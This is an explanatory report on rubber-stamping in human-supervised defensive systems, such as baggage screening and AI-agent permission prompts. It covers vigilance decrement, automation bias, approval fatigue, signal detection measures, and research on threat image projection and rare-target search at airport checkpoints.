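# Countermeasures against rubber-stamping in human-supervised defensive systems

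## What rubber-stamping is and how to tell whether review is real

Rubber-stamping means approving a machine's proposal without examining it in a way that could have changed the decision. It is a problem in human-supervised defensive systems, which detect or block threats and leave some or all of the decisions to a person. Examples include airport baggage scanners, missile batteries, the alert queues of computer security teams, and the prompts where an AI agent waits for permission to run a command. The reviewer is the person who decides, who may be a screener, an analyst, an operator or an ordinary user.

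An approval is a rubber stamp if the reviewer did not examine the item, even if the item was harmless. A reviewer who carefully examines a thousand items and agrees with the machine every time has not rubber-stamped any of them. The log entry is the same whether or not the reviewer examined the item, so rubber-stamping is hard for an outsider to detect.

### Dividing the work between machine and reviewer

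At a US airport checkpoint, the X-ray machine takes images of a bag, and its software can draw boxes around anything suspicious. An officer examines the images, can zoom in or change the colours, and either lets the bag through or asks for a search. Speed, Silva and colleagues built an emulator of such a station for *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers* (2015). They count one decision for a bag without boxes and two for a bag with them: how to interpret the boxes, and whether the whole bag is safe.

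The officer can therefore make a mistake by relying on the software whether or not it marks a bag. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, from errors of commission, in which a person follows a machine's wrong direction. An officer who passes a bomb because the software drew no box around it makes an error of omission, while one who pulls a harmless bag aside only because the software marked it makes an error of commission.

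The same checkpoint also shows the two basic ways of placing a person in such a system. In the standard lanes that Speed and colleagues describe, the officer must stop the belt for every item, and nothing moves on until the officer approves it. In the PreCheck lanes, for passengers who have registered in advance or otherwise qualify, the belt runs continuously unless the officer sees something and stops it. Designers tend towards the second arrangement where seconds matter, as in some modes of missile defence. Rubber-stamping looks different in the two arrangements. Where the system needs approval, an inattentive reviewer still has to press a button, and a very inattentive one brings the line to a halt. Where the system acts unless stopped, a reviewer can rubber-stamp by doing nothing, and one who has dozed off leaves the same record as one who has checked and agreed.

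### Why reviewers stop examining

The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's ability to detect signals the longer they spend on a monitoring task. During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers hunting U-boats over the Bay of Biscay missed more blips the longer they watched, although they were trained and clearly motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. His Clock Test replaced the radar screen with a six-inch pointer that moved one step a second around a blank white surface and skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes. Participants had to report the skips in sessions of up to two hours. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* reports that performance dropped drastically after the first half hour and stayed low. The National Academies chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports a smaller drop of about 10% after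 30 minutes, followed by a slower decline. A half-hour break fully restored performance. A telephone message urging participants to try harder also improved it sharply, but a briefing on when to expect more signals had no effect.

Mackworth's clock may not closely resemble a baggage scanner. The clock's skip lasted only an instant, while a bag stays on the screen until the officer moves the belt, and an officer whose mind has wandered can run the belt back. Speed and colleagues found that in bag screening and industrial inspection the vigilance decrement sometimes appears within 15 minutes, sometimes much later and sometimes not at all. The clock is probably a better model for watching a live sensor picture than for working through a queue.

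Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Complacency, which is closely related, is checking a machine less carefully when it seems to be working. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed the experiments on both up to that time. Both affected experts as well as novices. People became complacent when they had several tasks at once and the manual ones competed with the automated one for their attention, and simple practice did not cure this. Automation bias occurred in teams as well as individuals and persisted despite training and instructions, so an organisation cannot rely on telling its reviewers to be careful.

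A later experiment, described in the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, measured the size of the effect. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Ten correct suggestions were enough to make readers rely on the product, but the figures do not carry over to a working clinic, because the product did not exist and few hospitals would keep a real one that erred on 12 cases in 40.

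Habituation is the weakening of a response to a signal that recurs without consequence. The idea comes from research on animal learning, and *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of experiments, lists it among the early explanations of results like Mackworth's. Each prompt that turns out harmless gives a reviewer evidence that the next will be too, and when nearly all are harmless, approving quickly is a sensible bet. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) call the outcome among users of AI agents "approval fatigue", in which people approve prompt after prompt and stop attending to what they are approving. This is a position paper that draws partly on users' own accounts, so it is better evidence that the complaint is common than of how quickly attention fades.

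Supervisors also lose skill, though this happens more slowly still. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, drew on the control rooms of process plants to argue that automation takes away the practice a good supervisor depends on. An experienced operator who has spent years watching an automated process may have become an inexperienced one, and will have to take over just when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge suspected that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire. More practice would not help if engineers installed the computer because it decides better than a person can. Bainbridge called monitoring such a computer "an impossible task", because the person has no sound basis for checking its decisions and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

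### What to count

Four quantities describe a reviewer's work. The hit rate is the share of threats shown to the reviewer that the reviewer catches. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the reviewer stops. Prevalence is the share of items in the stream that are threats, real or artificial. The threshold is how suspicious a reviewer must be before raising an alarm.

Organisations usually have a different figure to hand, the approval rate, which alone does not measure the quality of review. Suppose 1,000 items arrive and 30 of them are threats. One reviewer rejects exactly those 30. Another rejects 30 items at random, which catches 0.9 threats on average and has a 40% chance of catching none. A third catches half the threats and wrongly stops 15 harmless items. All three approve 97% of the items, a rate that also occurs in practice when AI coding agents prompt users for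 approval.

| Reviewer | Threats caught (of 30) | Harmless items stopped (of 970) | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects exactly the bad items | 30 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 97% |
| Catches half | 15 | 15 | 50% | 1.5% | 97% |
| Rejects at random | about 1 | about 29 | 3% | 3% | 97% |

With prevalence *p*, hit rate *H* and false alarm rate *F*, the approval rate is 1 − [*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*]. Knowing the approval rate and the prevalence is not enough to work out *H* and *F*, because that leaves one equation with two unknowns, and outside an experiment the prevalence is usually unknown too. Accuracy is no better a guide, because if 30 of 1,000 items are threats, a reviewer who approves them all unread is right 97% of the time. A hit rate well above the false alarm rate is the sign of real review. If the two rates are equal, the reviewer's decisions are unrelated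 to which items are threats, whatever the approval rate.

A high hit rate is not enough either, because a reviewer can achieve one by lowering the threshold. Signal detection theory, the standard statistical account of such decisions, separates the threshold from sensitivity, the ability to tell threats from harmless items. In the simplest version, sensitivity is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. A reviewer with a *d′* of 2 and a lenient threshold might catch 84% of threats and wrongly stop 16% of harmless items. With the same *d′* and a strict threshold, the reviewer would catch 50% and wrongly stop 2.3%. In the stream of 1,000 items, the lenient threshold would catch 25 threats with 155 false alarms, and the strict threshold would catch 15 with 22 false alarms.

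Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether sensitivity or the threshold for reporting a signal changes during a long watch. In that year Broadbent and Gregory attributed the decrement to a stricter threshold, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. *Vigilance and Target Detection* mostly supports Broadbent and Gregory and limits true losses of sensitivity to very demanding tasks. Speed and colleagues, citing a meta-analysis of 42 studies, treat the loss of sensitivity as well established. *The vigilance decrement* reports more recent challenges to that view and revives a third possibility, that the observer stops looking for part of the time. This would lower both hits and false alarms, and would be hard to distinguish statistically from a stricter threshold combined with lower sensitivity. The choice of remedy depends on which explanation is right. Rest may help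 a reviewer whose eyes are tired, but one who has stopped expecting threats needs some reason to expect them.

### Why approval matters for AI defences

Rubber-stamping matters more when the machine proposes plans. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes that people counter the dangers of advanced AI with AI services, each built for a bounded task, including surveillance, planning and defence against hostile AI agents. Machines would handle fast tactical responses, while people would keep control of the goals and choose among strategic options "deliberated at a human pace". Drexler finds the case for handing strategic control to machines surprisingly weak, since advisers that can make excellent decisions can offer excellent options instead. This arrangement works only if people actually weigh the options. If they always approve the top-ranked one, they keep their formal authority,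 but the machine's choices become the institution's, and any error or bias in those choices carries into policy.

### Countermeasures, and what to ask of each

Organisations have tried five broad kinds of countermeasure, and the research on causes gives grounds for both hope and doubt about each.

Test threats are artificial threats inserted into the real stream of work to see whether the reviewer catches them. In threat image projection (TIP), software projects stored X-ray images of threats into images of real passenger bags. In a covert test, an instructed person tries to bring a real prohibited item past the reviewer. Test threats make a hit rate measurable where real threats are too rare to count. They also raise prevalence, which may affect how readily reviewers raise an alarm. Bainbridge noted that raising the rate of signals was already a common suggestion for keeping operators alert,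 but warned that faking computer failures would be a mistake because operators would stop trusting the computer. Projecting a knife into an image of a suitcase does not fake a scanner failure, though the distinction is less clear when the software is itself supposed to find the knife.

Limits on time and volume shorten the session or cut the task load, which is the number of items a reviewer must decide per unit of time. Mackworth's half-hour break is the classic support for shorter sessions. *Vigilance and Target Detection* supports lower volume with the finding that detection gets slower and less accurate as events come faster.

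Friction is a step added so that approving takes more time or thought. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build it into AI agents at strategic points, alongside rotation of overseers and training to recognise fatigue. Bainbridge's old objection to written logs applies to friction too. Plants used to make operators keep these logs so that they would pay attention to the instruments, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

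A second person may catch what the first one missed if the two judge separately, but this can't be assumed, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias also occurs in teams. Mandated dissent goes further by giving a person or unit a standing duty to argue against the prevailing judgment. It is meant to counter agreement among people as much as trust in machines. Its weakness is that colleagues can start to discount someone who always objects.

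The value of a trial of any such measure depends on what the investigators measured, on whom, for how long, at what load, and whether the threats were real or artificial. Speed and colleagues designed an experiment that would record hits, false alarms, decision times and eye movements, rather than just an approval rate. They planned to test about 240 working officers from six airports, each with at least a year in the job, rather than student volunteers. The officers would examine bags for two hours without a break, at their own pace, which was assumed to be ten seconds an image. Bombs or bomb parts would appear in 9.9% of the mock bags, a far higher share than at any real checkpoint, and no passengers would be waiting. This design can detect a vigilance decrement, but not the effects of operational pressure, meaning high volume, time limits, short staffing or a crisis that lasts for weeks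 or years. Two hours is also too short to show whether skills decay or whether months of uneventful bags dull an officer's response.

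## Threat image projection at airport checkpoints

The idea of planting false signals is older than airport screening. In 1964 the psychologist Donald Broadbent noted that people had often suggested mixing artificial signals with real ones to make industrial inspectors and people monitoring radar more efficient. Airports have a particularly good reason to try it, because bombs are so rare in carry-on bags that screeners get almost no practice at finding them.

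Threat image projection software dates from the early 1990s. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which then regulated airport screening in the US, issued requirements for it in 1996, according to the US Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2002). Malone, Berkowitz and Felbinger wrote the plan for a trial at Los Angeles International Airport. Some early versions projected images at fixed intervals, so screeners could tell when one was due. Others showed a threat when the machine was empty, or a threat larger than the bag around it. Screeners could pass these tests without really looking for threats, and a milder form of this problem persists today.

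The FAA was also slow to decide how airports should run TIP. Maguire and Dunn evaluated TIP for the CTX 5000, a checked-baggage scanner that detects explosives automatically. In 1999 the FAA was still promising auditors that it would issue procedures and guidance (Stefani, 1999, *Report on the Follow-up Audit of Deployment of Explosives Detection Equipment*).

Installation at large airports began in 2000. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reports a plan to install 1,200 machines at 454 airports by the end of 2002, most costing $40,000 to $50,000 each. The FAA had also hoped to use TIP results to set performance standards for the companies that ran the checkpoints, although delays made that unlikely. TIP was thus meant from early on both to keep screeners alert and to grade them.

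### How a projection works

Each machine holds a library of X-ray images of guns, knives, bombs and other prohibited items. The FAA required at least 350 images in 2000, and the library it received had nearly 2,400. QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* describes how, in Britain, the company also reviews the images in each new library for quality and consistency on behalf of the regulators.

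The software picks a passenger's bag at random and inserts an item from the library at a random position in the bag's image. To make the result convincing, it must adjust the item's colour and brightness to suit whatever lies above or below it. Airports typically do this to 1% to 4% of bags, according to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025).

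A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it projected one. If it did, the item disappears and the screener has to examine the bag again, because the passenger may have packed a real threat as well. If it did not, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosive. A screener who misses a projected item gets a message saying so. The American version of 2000 also stopped the belt and told the screener to search the bag.

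The system records each projection as a hit or a miss. The screener's score is the hit rate, which airports often calculate every six months. Under European Union rules, a screener who scores below a set minimum must take further training and pass a test in interpreting X-ray images before returning to the job. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

TIP makes it harder for screeners to approve bags without looking. In ordinary screening, a person who waves every bag through will almost never learn of a mistake. If 2.9% of bags carry a projected item, the same person will see an error message about once every 34 bags, or about every six minutes at the ten seconds per bag that Speed and colleagues assumed in their experiment on US officers. The projected items interrupt the long run of harmless bags that might otherwise lead a screener to stop checking,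 but only controlled experiments can show whether they improve the detection of real threats.

The feedback can also encourage a new kind of rubber-stamping. Buser and colleagues cite an earlier warning by Schwaninger that screeners who meet threats only through TIP may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it projected nothing. Such screeners may have come to think of every threat as a test, but the message means only that the suspicious object was not one, so it could still be a real threat.

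### Projected items and whole-bag images

Screeners at a passenger checkpoint can see the bags going in, so the software has to add threats to images of real bags. Screeners of checked baggage often work out of sight of the luggage, so the software can show them a prepared image of a bag that does not exist. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) studied both methods in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*.

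Police experts built the library of prepared images around 64 improvised bombs, chosen to represent different types. They combined each bomb with eight bags of varying difficulty, as rated by eight screening experts, and kept a version of each bag without the bomb. The library therefore had 1,024 images (64 × 8 × 2).

Preparing the whole image lets someone inspect it and discard it if it looks wrong. The harmless versions also make it possible to measure a proper false alarm rate, which projection onto real bags cannot do. At a checkpoint, the system records a "non-TIP alarm" whenever a screener presses the button for a bag with no projected item. Hofer and Schwaninger found that individual screeners' rates of these alarms ranged from 0% to 19%. Such an alarm may be a mistake, or the screener may have spotted a real knife or an oversized bottle of liquid.

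Without a false alarm rate, a manager cannot tell whether a high score reflects skill or only a readiness to press the button. Where pay or retraining depends on the score, screeners have a reason to press the button more readily, which leads to more searches and a longer queue.

Hofer and Schwaninger also examined whether the scores were consistent by comparing each screener's hit rate on even-numbered days with their rate on odd-numbered days. If the scores reflected a stable ability, the two should have correlated closely. Among 333 checkpoint screeners, who saw one projected threat for every 50 bags, the correlation was only 0.19 for one month of data and 0.33 for seven months. Among 74 checked-baggage screeners, who saw one prepared image for every 30 bags, it was 0.70 for one month and 0.94 for sixteen months.

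This does not establish that prepared images are the better method, because the two groups differed in other ways. The checked-baggage screeners had a harder library, and their scores varied more. Nearly all the checkpoint screeners did very well, apparently from the first weeks, which left few differences between them to measure. Random placement probably added to the problem, since the same gun is easier to see in a half-empty bag than under a laptop.

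### Do high scorers catch more real items?

A TIP score is useful for judging security only if it reflects how well screeners detect real objects. The FAA made an early attempt to check this at the airport in Reno, Nevada, in late 1998 and early 1999. Its investigators used physical objects to test the five screeners with the best TIP scores and the five with the worst. Bogdan Dzakovic, a member of the FAA's covert testing unit, later said that one of the worst TIP scorers had been exceptionally good at finding the objects, and that a manager had ordered him to leave that screener out.

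The manager denied the allegation, and the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found no evidence for it. The office did criticise the study's method, because the TIP scores came from the screening company's records and dated from well before the covert tests. With only ten people, the study would have settled little even if its method had been sound. An FAA evaluation in 2000 found TIP useful as an additional measure of screeners' ability. Mitroff and colleagues later reported a correlation of 0.31 between TIP and covert-test results in one dataset and no correlation in another.

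Buser and colleagues analysed a far larger dataset of 1,199,838 TIP events (single showings of a projected threat) from 728 screeners at a European airport between July 2015 and June 2019. The airport aimed to project a threat onto 2.9% of bags. Screeners knew that TIP was used to monitor them, and they usually rotated away from the X-ray screen after about 20 minutes. The machines had no automated explosive detection, so the screeners were not approving a computer's judgment. The results therefore show how well people searched images themselves, but provide little evidence about whether they would overrule software that had missed a bomb.

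The researchers matched about 1,184 covert tests by the airport's auditors, all at the X-ray position, with the TIP results of the screener on duty from the six months before and after each test. The screeners caught 79% of the prohibited items. Screeners with TIP scores one standard deviation higher had 1.46 times the odds of catching an item, equivalent to a chance of about 85% rather than 79%. The 1.46 figure comes from the results table and fits the model's coefficient, but the text gives 1.48.

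This is good evidence that TIP scores contain real information about screeners, although "predicted" may not be quite the right word, because some of the TIP results were collected after the covert test, when staff had already discussed the outcome with the screener. A screener who missed a knife might have concentrated harder for the next few months, which would have weakened the relationship between TIP scores and covert test results.

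The difficulty of a covert test affected detection much more than the screener's TIP score did. By the published coefficients, a screener with an average score had about an 82% chance of catching a gun at the reference checkpoint in the easiest class of test, 61% in the middle class and 35% in the hardest. A score one standard deviation above average raised the chance in the hardest class only to 44%. The airport's quality control team reviewed the difficulty ratings after each test, and knowing that a screener had missed an item may have led the team to rate it as harder. Even so, a screener with a good TIP score can evidently miss a well-hidden weapon.

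Screeners also did better on TIP than in the covert tests, probably because TIP items are easier to find. Some look unrealistic, and the software places them at random, whereas an auditor can hide an object among others. The researchers point out that a 90% TIP score doesn't mean a screener will stop 90% of real threats. The score is better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many weapons get through.

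### How many test images a fair score needs

Comparing screeners fairly takes more test images than one might expect. One screener may draw an easy gun in an empty tray while another draws a bomb seen edge-on behind a laptop. Over many images this luck evens out. Reliability measures how far it has done so. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners:

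reliability = variance in true ability ÷ (variance in true ability + variance from error)

A reliability of 0 means the differences are all luck, and 1 means luck plays no part. The usual advice is to require at least 0.7 for comparing groups or getting a first impression. If the result has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, the reliability should be at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9.

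To estimate reliability, Buser and colleagues split each screener's TIP events randomly into two halves and correlated the two hit rates across all screeners. They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the results. The Spearman-Brown formula then shows how reliability changes with the number of events. If a test has reliability *r*₁, a test *k* times as long has reliability

*r*₂ = *k r*₁ ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*₁]

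Rearranging this gives the length needed for any target:

*k* = *r*₂(1 − *r*₁) ÷ [*r*₁(1 − *r*₂)]

In the first half-year, 93 events gave a reliability of 0.7. For a reliability of 0.8, *k* is (0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.7 × 0.2), or about 1.71, and 93 × 1.71 is 159 events. For 0.9, *k* is about 3.86, which gives 359 events. The researchers' figure is 357, and the difference comes from rounding.

At a prevalence of 2.9%, a screener must examine about 5,500 bags to see 159 projected threats. At ten seconds a bag, that would take 15 hours at the screen, or 46 turns of 20 minutes. By the eighth six-month period, the requirement had doubled.

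| Target reliability | First half-year: events needed | Bags at 2.9% | Screeners with too few events | Eighth half-year: events needed | Bags at 2.9% | Screeners with too few events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 3,200 | 16% | 189 | 6,500 | 53% |
| 0.8 | 159 | 5,500 | 25% | 324 | 11,200 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 357 | 12,300 | 52% | 728 | 25,100 | 100% |

The formula's estimates for TIP agreed well with reliabilities the researchers had measured directly for up to 100 events. This agreement was not assured, because the formula comes from standardised tests, whereas every TIP image is different and a screener's ability may change over six months.

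Their main conclusion, that about 100 events are enough, therefore applies to a reliability of 0.7 and to a library that screeners do not find too easy. A reliability of 0.7 does not meet the recommended standard for sending an individual to retraining. In the last half-year, more than four in five screeners had seen too few images for a reliability of 0.8, and none had seen enough for 0.9.

Some retraining decisions can still be sound when reliability is low. Reliability describes how well scores separate one screener from another, not how close each score is to the screener's true hit rate. A screener whose true hit rate is 95% will rarely score below 90% on 100 projected items, so a 70% minimum would correctly clear that person even if the scores ranked screeners unreliably. Errors are more likely where the minimum is close to many screeners' true hit rates, or where an airport pays bonuses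 according to rank.

### Why the scores became less informative

The number of events needed rose because screeners' scores rose. Their average hit rate had been below 90% in the first five half-years. As more of them approached the maximum, the real differences between them shrank. Measurement error also shrank, as it normally does when most results are hits, but more slowly. By the end, each projected threat gave the airport about half as much information about which screeners were better as it had at the start.

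Screeners also had fewer chances to build up a score. The study's figures imply about 340 events per screener in the first half-year and about 200 in the eighth. The airport attributed this to more staff spending part of their time in other areas or on screening machines outside the study. Both trends helped raise the share of screeners with too few events.

The higher hit rate may reflect real improvement, through experience, training or better recruitment, but screeners may also have come to know the images. Each of the airport's two libraries held about 1,000 images at a time, showing each threat item from four angles, and the airport replaced at least 10% of them a year. A screener who stayed for all four years and saw the average of 345 projections every half-year would have seen about 2,760 in total, and each item roughly four or five times. The bag would have been different each time,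 so the screener could not have memorised the whole picture, but the outline of a particular bomb might have become familiar.

Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners got better at detecting projected threats because they became more skilled or because they came to know the image library. Only skill should help them find a bomb they have never seen. The covert-test analysis has no term for time, so it does not show whether screeners also became better at finding real items. Screeners clearly kept responding to projected threats through four years of routine work, but the study leaves open how well TIP keeps them attentive over the years.

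### Images that look artificial

Screeners may also recognise some projected threats because the images look artificial. Bassetti's two years of observation, interviews and video at an Italian airport suggested this, as Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) recount in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*. Bassetti (2017) drew on the same fieldwork in *Airport security contradictions* to describe how a change involving TIP could increase workers' resistance.

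To find out how common such images were, the three researchers interviewed nine screeners and then asked 51 others to rate 600 TIP images from 14 machines at a European airport. At least 12 people rated each image. The raters judged 34% of the images unrealistic in some way. In 17% of images, the item seemed to pass through a solid object, such as the heel of a shoe. In 15%, it lay at an implausible angle to the things around it. About a quarter showed a scenario unlikely in a real attack, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

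Raters found a fault in 65% of images where the software had projected the item onto a tray of loose belongings, such as shoes and jackets, but in only 8% of those where it had used a bag or suitcase. A crowded bag gives the software more places to put an item without it looking strange. The ratings may miss some faults, because people can report only what they consciously notice and few screeners have seen a real bomb on an X-ray. However, when asked for a general impression, raters called only 14% of the images artificial.

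If these faults revealed the threats, a TIP score might measure little more than skill at spotting bad image editing. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested this with 83 screeners and the same 600 images, along with a threat-free version of each. The screeners marked where they saw a threat or passed the image as safe. Threats appeared in 25% of the images, a far higher share than at a checkpoint.

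Items at an odd angle were about 6.5 percentage points easier to find, but items that seemed to pass through other objects were no easier. The researchers suggest that screeners notice an unusual angle early, but notice that a bomb is passing through a shoe only after they have seen the bomb. About one image in six had an alignment fault, so removing these faults would raise the miss rate at the airport by only about 1.1 points, from 11.7% to 12.8%. Excluding images of simple, uncluttered baggage had a larger effect, lowering the detection rate by about ten points.

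Screeners are therefore mostly finding the threats rather than image faults, though often in places where threats are easy to find. The estimate of 1.1 points depends on the assumptions of a statistical model, because the researchers used existing images and did not add or remove faults. Still, five images in six have no alignment fault, so the estimate would have to be very wrong for image faults to be the main reason for the 88% hit rate.

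Easy tests can also train screeners poorly. In the laboratory study *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found that test items improved the search for rare targets only when they closely resembled those targets. Screeners who get used to guns lying in the open may not be well prepared for one that has been deliberately concealed.

### Keeping the test hard

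Buser and colleagues recommend that airports monitor the average hit rate and replace more of the image library when it approaches 90%, starting with the items that nearly everyone finds. This should spread the scores out again and make the images less familiar to screeners. Replacing images also makes results harder to compare over time, because a fall from 92% to 85% may reflect the new images and not the screeners. An airport could keep some images unchanged for comparison, but screeners would come to know those best.

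Another way to improve reliability is to collect more events, either by projecting threats more often or by calculating scores over a longer period. More projections mean more interruptions, since each one that a screener catches requires a second look at the bag. A longer period makes it take longer to notice that a screener needs help, and it averages over months in which their performance may have changed.

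To make the images more realistic, Riz à Porta and colleagues propose projecting more threats onto bags and cluttered images. Only 6% of images of at least medium complexity had placement or alignment faults, compared with 24% of all images. The software would need to recognise such images. One existing method estimates clutter from fine variations in brightness, and opacity from the share of dark pixels. Its developers tested it on one type of X-ray machine, so an airport would have to adjust it for others. The software should also keep projecting threats onto some simple trays, because screeners could otherwise learn that those trays did not need checking.

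Prepared images of whole bags would allow staff to remove unrealistic scenes in advance, but they do not work where screeners can see the real bags. Newer scanners that show several views or a rotatable 3D image might help software place items more convincingly, but they might also create different faults, and findings from older machines may not apply to them.

Checkpoints would still need covert tests even with all of these changes. TIP tests only how well screeners read X-ray images, while an auditor can also test hand searches and pat-downs, and can remind staff that a threat may be a physical object. But covert tests are too rare to grade individual screeners. Those in the airport study had an average of 2.5 each, compared with more than 1,000 TIP events.

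Covert tests also do little good if no one acts on the results. The FAA's covert testing unit found high failure rates throughout its existence, and the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General saw no sustained improvement by the screening companies. FAA headquarters sent letters of correction to airlines, and the agency imposed fines, but headquarters did not track whether anyone had fixed the problems.

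## Experiments on rare threats: whether test threats help screeners find real ones

A TIP score helps identify the screeners who are better at finding real threats, but this does not show that projected threats improve anyone's detection. The argument that they do comes mostly from laboratory work on the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. If rarity causes misses, showing screeners more threats, even fake ones, should prevent some misses.

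### How rarity leads to misses

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published the best-known demonstration of the low prevalence effect in 2005, using an artificial baggage-screening task. When they cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers have since found the effect in searches for letters, road hazards and signs of cancer in mammograms. Trained radiologists and airport officers show it too.

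Psychologists soon disagreed about the cause of the misses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, attributed them to haste. Someone who has pressed the "no" key dozens of times in a row may press it again before noticing that this image is different. When participants could correct their last answer, they missed fewer targets. If haste were the only cause, rare threats would be a smaller problem at checkpoints, where an officer can run the belt back.

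Later experiments found that letting people correct their answers had only a marginal effect when the search was difficult, according to *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*. Forcing people to wait before answering did not remove the prevalence effect either. Searching a cluttered suitcase is difficult, so haste probably explains only some of the misses at an airport.

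Two experiments that Becker and colleagues describe suggest that much of the prevalence effect arises when people decide whether a target is present. Taylor and colleagues asked participants to pick the item that most resembled the target, instead of saying whether a target was there. The prevalence effect disappeared, and people often picked the actual target. When Gillies and Kosovicheva then also asked participants whether the item they had picked was a target, the effect came back.

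The largest synthesis of this research also suggests that rarity affects people's willingness to report a target more than their ability to detect one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a prevalence of 1% to 30% and one of 40% to 60%. At the lower prevalence, people's threshold for reporting a target was higher by an average of 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, barely differed (0.13, with an interval that included zero). The true shift in threshold may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

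Rarity can also shorten the search. In a common account, from Wolfe and Van Wert, observers have two thresholds: how suspicious an object must look before they call it a target, and how long they search before giving up. The second matters because screeners cannot judge an object they never look at. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that in baggage searches, lower prevalence reduces both hits and false alarms, speeds up "no" answers and leads people to look at fewer objects.

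### What a lower threshold costs

Suppose every bag gives a screener an impression of how suspicious it is. Harmless bags average 0 on this scale and bags with threats average 2.5, each with a standard deviation of 1, so *d′* is 2.5. A screener who raises the alarm at 1.98 or above catches 70% of threats, which matches the 30% miss rate that Wolfe and colleagues found at 1% prevalence. If the threshold drops to 1.02, the screener catches 93%, as their participants did at 50% prevalence. The value of 2.5 is only an assumption, but any fixed value would give the same pattern. In 10,000 bags with 10 threats, the results are:

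| Alarm threshold | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Threats caught (of 10) | Harmless bags stopped (of 9,990) | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.98 | 70% | 2.4% | 7.0 | about 240 | 2.5 |
| 1.02 | 93% | 15.4% | 9.3 | about 1,540 | 2.5 |

The change doesn't make the screener any better at telling threats from harmless bags, and each additional threat caught requires more than 500 additional searches. The strict threshold produces about 240 errors, compared with about 1,540 for the lenient one. An airport might still prefer the lenient threshold because a missed bomb is far worse than an unnecessary search, but it would need enough staff to do the searches.

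Therefore, even if screeners caught more real threats, that would not be enough to show that TIP makes them better at telling threats from harmless items. The false alarm rate could settle the question, but checkpoint TIP does not provide it.

### Bursts of frequent targets

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven methods that Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007 to reduce the tendency to miss rare targets. They had two people search together, slowed responses down, put several targets in one image, mixed rare targets with common ones, and temporarily made targets more frequent. Only one method increased the detection of rare targets. It used short bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback after each answer, while the remaining trials had rare targets and no feedback. False alarms also rose, as they do when people need less evidence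 to report a target.

In 2013 Wolfe and colleagues tested the method on newly trained US checkpoint officers. The officers also missed rare targets, and a burst with feedback again made observers more willing to report a threat. Caruso and colleagues note that this change carried over into the next run of rare targets. The result is encouraging because the study tested the right people, but an effect that lasts into the next run of an experiment may not last through months of shifts. Becker and colleagues list the 2013 study among the few in which prevalence affected sensitivity, so the threshold for reporting a threat may not be the only thing that changes.

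A burst would take a working screener off the line, whereas TIP scatters its test threats through the day. Becker and colleagues compared the two arrangements with 102 students, who searched images of 12 letters for a T among Ls. In the control condition, 10% of 250 images contained a T and nobody received feedback. In the other two conditions, participants saw the same mix plus 50 images with feedback, either in a burst halfway through or scattered among the rest. Participants in both found more of the Ts in the ordinary images, and the two arrangements did not differ significantly. They also took longer to decide that no T was present, about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8.

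Unlike in 2007, false alarms did not rise. That would favor TIP if it held for baggage, but it may not, because a T is hard to mistake for an L once someone looks at it. Participants gave so few false alarms in every condition that the researchers could not calculate the usual measures of sensitivity and threshold. False alarms are much more likely with baggage, where a hairdryer can look a bit like a gun.

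The students also saw test targets far more often than screeners do. In the scattered version, 75 of 300 images (25%) contained a T. The European airport that Buser and colleagues studied aimed for 2.9%.

### From one kind of threat to another

Terrorists may use a weapon that does not resemble any in the image library. Becker and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 160 participants had to report either a T or an O among Ls and Qs. The researchers varied how many of the 50 test images contained each letter. The more often a letter appeared in the test images, the more its detection improved, and detection did not improve for a letter that never appeared in them.

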